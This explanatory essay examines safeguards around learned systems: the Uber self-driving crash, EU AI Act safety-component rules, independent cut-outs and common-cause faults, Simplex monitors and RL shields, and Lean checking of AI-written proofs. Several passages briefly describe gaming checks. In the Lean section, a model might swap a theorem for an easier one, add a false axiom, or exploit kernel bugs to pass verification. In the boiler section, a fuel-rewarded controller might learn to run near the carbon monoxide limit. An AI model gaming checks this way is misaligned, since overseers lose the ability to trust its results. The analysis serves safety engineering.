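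In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on the framework (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, give people a right to fast review, and ensure that a human can override high-risk decisions. The government is unlikely to support the bill while developing its own safeguards, according to an article on Chaney's website (2026).

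In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement about the bill, Kate Chaney MP cites a recent case in aged care. For most of a year, an algorithm decided older Australians' funding, and staff could not override its mistakes. The government changed this after a revolt in the Senate, but Chaney says the fix applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect".

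## Written rules acting on learned perception: the 2018 Uber crash

Some written rules are reasonable only when their input is correct, unlike Robodebt's averaging rule, which would have produced false debts even from perfect records. In a hybrid pipeline, a rule's input often comes from a learned component. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept misclassifying her. Rules that engineers had written partly to limit false alarms then stopped the car from braking hard.

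The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was following a mapped test route after dark, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

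Developers usually train the software that recognises objects, and the NTSB mentions machine learning as one reason to expect errors from such systems. Engineers wrote the rules for how the car should respond to each classification.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
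| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
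| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but holds back hard braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Driver takes the wheel |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour, mainly for a planned right turn. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

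### How new labels erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on the object's label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. An unknown object got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. Suppose a person walks sideways at 1.5 metres per second, and a tracker records a new position every half-second. Two positions are enough to show the movement. If the label changes each time, the tracker never has more than one position, so it cannot calculate a speed. The rule makes some sense, because joining the positions of two different objects would create a movement that never happened.

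The lost history is only part of the explanation. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had about a second of unbroken tracking, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It apparently gave more weight to the goal attached to the label than to her sideways movement.

Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict such a crossing from the person's speed if the label stayed the same. Uber trained its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

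### The rules on hard braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the driver could take over, but the software did not alert the driver when the second began.

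If the danger remained afterwards, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the crash. If it would not, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would make the collision less severe.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows how these rules worked together. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Even if braking at 7 m/s² had begun instantly, the stopping distance would have been

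19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26.6 metres.

Removing the one-second delay would have changed little by itself, because the software would still not have braked hard for a collision it could not prevent. If Uber had removed that rule too, braking would have needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds were left. The car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s² per second that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at less than 25 mph.

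Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that stops suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although that figure doesn't show how many followed a sudden stop. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

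### Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. Volvo and Uber said this was because the radars in the two systems used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

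Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

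In the simulations, Volvo's system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. That was only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency, so much of the Volvo system's advantage came from braking hard at once. Volvo's system also had the advantage of not depending on Uber's classifications. Because Uber's emergency rules relied on those classifications, the same perception error undermined both normal driving and emergency braking (a common-cause failure).

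Uber solved the technical obstacles before it resumed road tests in December 2018, by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority.

### The driver as the last safeguard

With Volvo's braking off, Uber relied on the driver to respond in emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which company policy prohibited. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time.

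People are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail, and the NTSB calls the resulting inattention "automation complacency." The driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The software's usual reliability gave her less reason to watch the road, so she was less independent of it than she appeared.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made the recording easier. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, even though Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The company had no dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management.

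### Which part failed?

Each of the main choices had a defence, but the defence assumed that something else would work.

| Choice | Reason for it | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with imperfect object recognition | A prototype will make mistakes | Other safeguards |
| Delaying hard braking | Fewer sudden stops for false alarms | A driver who was watching |
| Switching off Volvo's braking | Radar interference and conflicting commands | Uber's software or the driver braking instead |
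| Using one employee per car | Recording events had become easier | The driver's attention |

Testing each part separately could easily have missed the danger. A test that scored each classification on its own would have counted the changing labels as a few ordinary errors. A test of the delay might have shown that it reduced needless stops, as Uber intended. The driver had passed her training and received an award for her performance.

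The individual parts were still flawed. Leaving jaywalkers out of the prediction software was a mistake, and an engineer could have exposed the tracking problem by feeding that software a series of changing labels, but only after suspecting that the labels changed so often. A test-track run with a dummy pushing a bicycle could have revealed the danger without anyone guessing its cause, which is one reason system safety theory concentrates on interactions between parts. Road mileage was a poor substitute for such a test, since Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

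In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. The company had changed several things by then, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

### The Board's conclusions

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it blamed on a poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

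Read alone, the probable cause understates Uber's part in the crash. There is a good case for naming the driver first, because she broke a clear rule and an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But the simulations suggest that Volvo's braking would have done so too, and Uber chose to switch it off. Uber could also change every safeguard, while the driver controlled only one. The full report is more balanced, because 11 of its 19 findings concern Uber's design or management and two concern the driver's attention.

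The NTSB addressed all its recommendations to organisations. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, to make developers submit safety reports, which NHTSA would evaluate. It asked Arizona to require risk plans from developers and have experts review them before allowing tests, and it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. The NTSB closed the recommendation to Uber in April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Another developer acquired the Uber unit after the crash.

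### Approving the complete driving system

Uber broke no federal safety standard in 2018 by switching off Volvo's emergency braking, because no standard required emergency braking. International rules are now moving towards assessing the whole driving system. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. They consist of a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and a Global Technical Regulation that countries can adopt into their own law.

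Both require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that an approval authority or designated assessor can review the case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global text requires the case to cover the entire driving task and the manufacturer to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring its vehicles after they enter service.

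A manufacturer with Uber's 2018 design would have to explain how the car stays safe when its classifications keep changing. The draft discussed in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also includes a duty to mitigate unavoidable collisions, which conflicts with Uber's rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable. But a safety case helps only if the manufacturer thinks of the hazard or the assessor asks about it. The UN rules cover vehicle approval, so they may not apply to a prototype that a company is still testing with a safety driver.

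Neither text automatically changes US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of the global text, and must notify the forum in writing if it can't. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA submitted a paper in October 2026 that lists safety cases and safety management systems among its potential chapters. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth do.

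The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They require performance tests and documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to passengers or other road users.

Approval also has to cover later changes to the learned parts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises UN advice that AI software updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. If a manufacturer retrains its object recognition, the braking rules may behave differently even though nobody has edited them.

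## A learned controller behind an independent safety cut-out

Engineers often let a complicated controller run a machine and add a separate, simpler device that shuts the machine down if something goes dangerously wrong. Uber did the opposite when it switched off the only braking system in its car that did not depend on its own software's classifications.

Suppose a learned controller in a household gas boiler adjusts the mix of gas and air to save fuel. If it lets in too little air, the flame produces carbon monoxide, which can kill the people in the house. A cut-out measures the carbon monoxide and closes the gas valve when the reading passes a fixed limit. The cut-out works much like a gate, but it checks the effects of the controller's commands instead of the commands themselves.

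### The intent test and the failure test

The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems include the example of an AI that tunes combustion in household gas appliances. AI inside a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product and products of that kind need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks them before sale. Mass-produced gas appliances need this assessment, so the AI's classification depends on whether it is a safety component.

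A component can qualify as a safety component in two ways. One is an intent test, which a component passes if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider decides the purpose and states it in the instructions, technical documents and sales materials. A camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near passes this test.

The other is a failure test, which a component meets if a fault in it "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A provider can't avoid this test by describing its product as a convenience. The Commission's examples include an AI that times the closing of lift doors. Its provider may only want the lift to run efficiently, but a fault could injure someone.

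The combustion controller fails the intent test because its purpose is to save energy. The Commission would still treat it as a safety component if the appliance "is designed in a way" that a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. An AI that only chooses when to heat the house would not be a safety component, since the worst result is a cold home or a higher bill.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council changed the definition, partly because they thought it could make too many systems high-risk. The legal text now includes the intent test, and a new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or convenience. Another paragraph re-includes any AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety", so the combustion controller can still fall within the definition.

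That last paragraph leaves out property, which the main definition includes. If an AI that saves water in a washing machine could flood a kitchen but not hurt anyone, it seems to meet the definition and also fall under the exclusion.

### Does a cut-out change the classification?

The draft doesn't settle whether a separate cut-out takes the combustion controller outside the failure test. A manufacturer could argue that it does, because the draft requires the risk to be more than a theoretical possibility and to exist "in the product context". The draft also lists the system's architecture as key evidence. If the cut-out nearly always closes the valve in time, the manufacturer could say that a controller fault only cuts off the hot water.

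Other passages support the opposite reading. The Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and its examples include an AI that causes a product to "enter or remain in an unsafe state". A boiler filling with carbon monoxide has entered an unsafe state even if the cut-out is about to act.

Existing law on gas appliances makes the manufacturer's reading harder to accept in full. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/426* (2016) requires manufacturers to design appliances so that the failure of a controlling device does not lead to an unsafe situation, and so that controlling devices do not overrule safety devices. Every lawful boiler therefore needs some protection against a faulty controller. If any protection were enough to avoid the failure test, the test would apply only to boilers that are already illegal, and the Commission's example would have almost no use.

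Ignoring the cut-out altogether would also be a mistake, because a boiler with excellent separate protection would then have the same status as one with a poor cut-out, and the manufacturer would have less reason to pay for the better design. A sensible test would be based on how often the cut-out fails and whether the same fault could disable both the cut-out and the controller. The draft sets no threshold for either. It also dates from May, so it quotes the definition from before the July changes, which refers to faults that "could" endanger people. The amended Act uses "would". The final guidelines will have to address that difference and could address cut-outs at the same time.

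The cut-out's purpose is safety, but the Act doesn't classify it because a fixed limit on a sensor reading is not AI. If the manufacturer replaced it with a learned monitor, the monitor would pass the intent test and the manufacturer would have more duties under the Act. That is reasonable if a fixed limit is much easier to verify than a learned monitor.

### Machinery moves to its own law

The same design can face different rules in a factory. The Act's Annex I lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A laws, which include gas appliances, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. For products under Section B laws, only a few of the Act's articles apply, including the classification test, and the duties must come from the product's own law. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

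The Commission must now add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary laws it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties for other regulated products also begin. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, a manufacturer can follow the standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that it complies. The Machinery Regulation itself takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

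Industry had pressed for the change. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, insisted that at least machinery should move to Section B. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized firm saves up to €600,000 in the first year because it no longer faces two conformity assessments.

Trade unions objected to the move and the narrower definition. industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), a letter from a federation of industrial unions, argued that the Act already let providers include its requirements in their existing product assessments. The Commission's draft describes the same mechanisms, so the claim of double assessment looks overstated. The letter also asked for a binding guarantee that workers' protection would not fall. After the deal, industriAll Europe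 complained that the strictest safeguards would no longer apply automatically to machinery.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a forklift whose AI should brake when a collision is imminent. When a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI does not recognise the person, and the driver has to brake. The forklift kept no record, so nobody can later establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Ståhl and Romani worry that protections of this kind will be missing until 2028, and argue that standards can't create a protection that the law doesn't require.

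The gap is smaller than this suggests. The Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to any regulated product, so if the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its new rules at the same time as gas boilers. According to CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, the Machinery Regulation already requires an independent assessment when machinery uses AI in safety functions. The forklift's braking AI would also remain a safety component under the amended definition, because it is meant to prevent collisions. The narrower definition matters more for an AI that, for example, sets the forklift's speed to save battery power.

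The unions have a stronger case about what the new rules will contain. The amending regulation tells the Commission to keep protection consistent with the AI Act, but nobody yet knows how it will do so. The temporary reliance on standards doesn't help much at present. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI has come out. That standard covers a company's quality management, so it doesn't specify how well a forklift's brake must recognise people.

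### How much a cut-out reduces the risk

Engineers call each dangerous situation in which a protective device has to act a demand. Suppose the boiler's controller makes 10 dangerous demands a year, and the cut-out fails once in 1,000 demands. The expected number of accidents is then

10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year,

or one in a century. These numbers are hypothetical, and a real household boiler would need to do far better on both.

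The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the cut-out is no more likely to fail when the controller has just failed. Now suppose that 5% of the demands come from a faulty sensor that both devices use. The sensor reads too low, so the controller lets in too little air, and the cut-out sees no reason to act. The cut-out fails on all of these demands:

10 × 0.05 × 1 + 10 × 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.5 + 0.0095 ≈ 0.51 a year.

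That is an accident roughly every two years, about 51 times the previous rate. The sensor fault is a common-cause fault, meaning that it defeats both the controller and the cut-out meant to catch the controller's errors. The cut-out fails once in 1,000 demands on a test bench, but about once in 20 in this boiler.

In general, with *D* demands a year, a share *c* from a common cause and a failure rate *q* for the rest,

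accidents a year = D × (c + (1 − c) × q).

When *q* is 0.001, the common cause contributes more than everything else once *c* exceeds about 0.1%. Above that level, the obvious improvements do very little.

| Change to the boiler with the shared sensor | Accidents a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Make the cut-out ten times as reliable | 0.50 |
| Halve the controller's own mistakes | 0.50 |
| Halve the sensor faults | 0.26 |
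| Give the cut-out its own sensor | 0.01 |

The third row shows that a better model won't necessarily solve the problem. Retraining may halve the number of demands, but if the sensor faults stay the same, the remaining demands are the ones the cut-out can't handle.

The last row assumes that the two sensors never fail from a shared cause, which is optimistic. Two sensors of the same make may both drift in damp air, or one technician may calibrate both wrongly. Engineers often allow for this with a "beta factor", the share of a device's failures that also affect its duplicate. If two cut-outs each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in a million demands. With a beta factor of 5%, both would fail together about 51 times in a million. Using sensors that work on different physical principles usually helps more than adding another identical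 sensor.

### Testing the cut-out with the controller

A manufacturer that tests the controller and the cut-out separately could easily miss that they share a sensor. The cut-out would have to pass about 3,000 tests in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. If every test uses a working sensor, the cut-out could pass them all and still fail to detect 5% of real demands.

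Testing the whole boiler on a realistic mix of demands would find the problem much faster. Fifty-nine demands would give a 95% chance of meeting at least one blind spot. A single boiler would take about six years to produce that many, so testers have to cause the faults themselves. They could freeze the sensor's reading, cut its power or feed it a false value, and see whether the valve closes. This finds only the faults they think of, but a wiring diagram would show them a shared sensor.

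The tests also have to continue after the boiler is on sale. A cut-out that rarely acts can break without anyone noticing. Updating the learned controller can change the number and kinds of demands on the cut-out, even if the cut-out is unchanged. If training rewards the controller for saving fuel, it may learn to run just below the carbon monoxide limit, where a small disturbance can trigger the cut-out. The example's figure of 10 demands a year therefore applies only to one version of the model in one kind of home.

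### Backup controllers in aircraft

Closing the valve makes a boiler safe, but no similar shutdown makes an aircraft safe in flight. If its controller gives unsafe commands, something else has to fly it. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for this kind of problem. It has an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a monitor that selects which one is in control.

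The monitor repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where the aircraft could be by the next check if it followed the command.
3. If the backup could still recover from all of those positions, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The monitor has to switch while recovery is still possible, so engineers need to know how much room the backup needs. Take an aircraft that is descending at *v* metres per second. Suppose the monitor checks every *t* seconds, the backup takes *d* seconds to respond, and it can then accelerate the aircraft upwards at *a*. If the descent rate stays constant until the backup responds, the monitor must switch at a height of at least

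v × (t + d) + v² / 2a.

An aircraft descending at 50 metres per second, with a check every 0.1 seconds and a delay of 0.5 seconds, can fall 30 metres before the backup starts to slow it. At an upward acceleration of 20 m/s², stopping the descent takes another 62.5 metres. Below a height of 92.5 metres, the backup may therefore be too late, however well it flies.

This design is stronger than the boiler's cut-out because the monitor acts before the aircraft is in danger, and engineers can calculate in advance whether the backup will succeed. But it can have the same weakness. If the altimeter reads 30 metres too high, the monitor will switch at a true height of 62.5 metres, and the aircraft will hit the ground.

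ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a version of this design for unmanned aircraft in 2017, as standard F3269, and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. ASTM calls the approach run-time assurance. The design includes an input manager that checks the data for bad readings before the monitor uses them. The manufacturer can concentrate its strictest verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup. The complex function, which may be a learned model, doesn't have to meet the same standard by itself.

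The US Air Force has used a related system in its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. If the pilot faints or becomes disoriented and the aircraft is about to hit the ground, software rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb. The designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They were as worried about false alarms as Uber was, but their system waits only as long as a full recovery is still possible and then acts at full strength. Uber's car waited a second and braked hard only if that would prevent the crash.

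DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested learned controllers on its X-62A, a modified F-16, in 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In mock dogfights, the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of an ordinary F-16 at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off and fly the aircraft themselves, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

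The learned controllers flew impressively, but the flights are weak evidence about the safeguards, which were rarely needed. There were also only 21 flights. Even if none had needed a takeover, a true rate of about one flight in eight needing one would still be compatible with the record at 95% confidence.

### What a shield proves

The monitor can also run while a controller is still learning. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and receives rewards for good results, so it will try some bad actions. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a "shield", a component that blocks any action that could lead to a violation of a written safety rule. They illustrated it with a hot-water tank.

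Suppose the tank must always hold between 1 and 99 litres. Each second, an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres and a closed valve lets in none, while the household uses 0 or 1 litre. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. An open valve can raise the level by up to 6 litres in that time, so the shield lets the controller open it only at 93 litres or below. A closed valve can lower the level by up to 3 litres, so the shield lets the controller close it only at 4 litres or above. The shield also forces the valve to switch when leaving it as it is could take the level outside the limits.

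For more complicated systems, a program finds the permitted actions by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It starts with every state that satisfies the safety rule, then removes any state from which the environment could push the system out of the remaining set whatever the controller does. Removing some states can make others unsafe, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. Each remaining state has at least one action that keeps the system inside the set whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only such actions.

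If the system starts in the safe set and every permitted action keeps it there, it can never leave. This holds even if the controller is untrained, badly trained or malicious, so the proof is a much stronger result than any number of successful tests.

But the proof is about a model of the tank, so it applies to the real tank only if the two match. If the supply sometimes delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102 and flood the floor. The proof also assumes that the sensor reports the true level, that the valve responds to commands, and that the programmers implemented the shield correctly. It takes the safety rule as given too, so a shield that keeps the water level in range won't stop the controller from overheating the water if nobody wrote a temperature limit.

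In the boiler's arithmetic, a perfect shield would reduce *q* to zero. The sensor fault would still cause 0.5 accidents a year.

A shield can also affect what the controller learns. In a 2022 study, Hamilton, Dunlap, Johnson and Hobbs trained simulated agents with and without run-time assurance, and found that agents trained with it sometimes came to depend on it. An agent shielded from the results of its mistakes is less likely to learn to avoid them, unless its training penalises it whenever the monitor intervenes. Such an agent will probably trigger the monitor more often, so its safety depends even more on the monitor's assumptions.

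### Classifying AI by its role in a safety function

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions such as cut-outs and emergency brakes. Its standards mostly assume that engineers can trace each behaviour to a written requirement, which is difficult for a learned model. In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on this problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report classifies AI by its role in relation to a safety function.

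| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but can't make those decisions | Software that looks for faults in the robot's sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A model that writes code for an emergency brake |
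| B2 | Used only in development, with no such decisions | A model that suggests extra test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A combustion controller whose mistakes trigger the cut-out |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because engineers have separated the two well enough | An AI that chooses when to heat the house |

The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify other methods to fill the gaps. In Class III, they can't identify such methods. A small decision tree might be in Class I, while a large neural network would be in Class II at best. The two scales are independent, so a model's complexity doesn't determine how critical its role is to safety.

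A technical report contains no requirements, so a manufacturer can't formally comply with this one. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

The difference between levels C and D is close to the question the Commission left open about the boiler. The Commission could treat a controller as outside the failure test only if its manufacturer shows the kind of separation that level D requires. Besides including a cut-out, the manufacturer would have to examine the sensors, power supply and software that the controller and cut-out share. A boiler with a single carbon monoxide sensor for both would not qualify.

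## AI-written proofs and the program that checks them

A program that checks mathematical proofs comes closer than any other gate to removing the need to trust the model. Language models now write proofs too long for anyone to read, but a fairly small program can still reject the bad ones. Everything the program has to judge is written in the proof, so it needs no sensor and can't fail because of a false reading, as a boiler's cut-out can.

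Lean is the most popular program of this kind among mathematicians. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013. It checks formal proofs, which spell out every step down to the basic rules of logic. People used to write these by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof about the densest way to pack spheres took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI had produced in 11 days.

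### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

This line of Lean contains a complete theorem and its proof:

```
theorem bigger : ∃ n : Nat, 37 < n := ⟨38, by decide⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement, which says that some natural number is greater than 37. The part after it is the proof, which offers 38 and tells Lean to confirm by calculation that 37 is less than 38. Lean then does two things:

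1. Its outer software expands the short proof into a full one, with every logical step written out.
2. A core program, called the kernel, checks each step and accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly the given statement.

If the author had offered 30 instead of 38, Lean would have rejected the proof, whether the author was a mathematician or a language model. The software around Lean's kernel doesn't have to be reliable either, because the kernel checks whatever that software produces.

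Authors can leave a gap by writing `sorry` in place of a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that `sorry` closes any goal, even a false one, so a file that contains it hasn't proved anything yet. But `sorry` is useful for setting problems. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura) describes a tool called Comparator. A person writes the statement with `sorry`, a model sends back a version with the gap filled, and Comparator checks that the model hasn't swapped the statement for an easier one.

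### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

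About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, confirms that the three withdrawn ones did not. A formal version would almost certainly have exposed the mistake, because Lean's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that the unchecked manuscripts are worse. All three came from one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so a single error was likely to occur among those anyway. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the checked results.

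The local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, says roughly that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that OpenAI's models proved it for every dimension on 18 October, completed a Lean version the next day, and thereby settled two other well-known conjectures. Mathematicians had previously proved it only in two dimensions. A reader of the Lean version can run the checker and then needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, whereas a reader of the manuscripts without Lean code must follow the whole argument or trust somebody who has.

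Running the checker can also require a powerful computer. Xena describes an attempt to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on an ordinary machine, which quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Axioms and bugs in the kernel

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs no more than three standard axioms, but anyone can add others, and a model that added "0 = 1" could prove any statement. This is easy to catch, because Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses.

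Bugs in the kernel are harder to spot. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a precise report. It could also get past Comparator, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

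The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker by a different programmer. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the proof put the faulty expression in a place that one program did not check and the other checked incorrectly. Two checkers with different bugs give good protection against accidental errors, since few will trigger both bugs, but less protection against someone who knows both bugs and builds a proof to fit them. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

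Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that second checkers were worth the trouble and knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in the kernel, and the second checker nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second checker catches an error that the kernel misses in an ordinary proof.

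Lean has since added four more checkers, as de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent and that the software that compiles and runs con-leche has no relevant bug. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so the argument is slightly circular. Users can reduce the risk from the compiler by running a second version written in another programming language.

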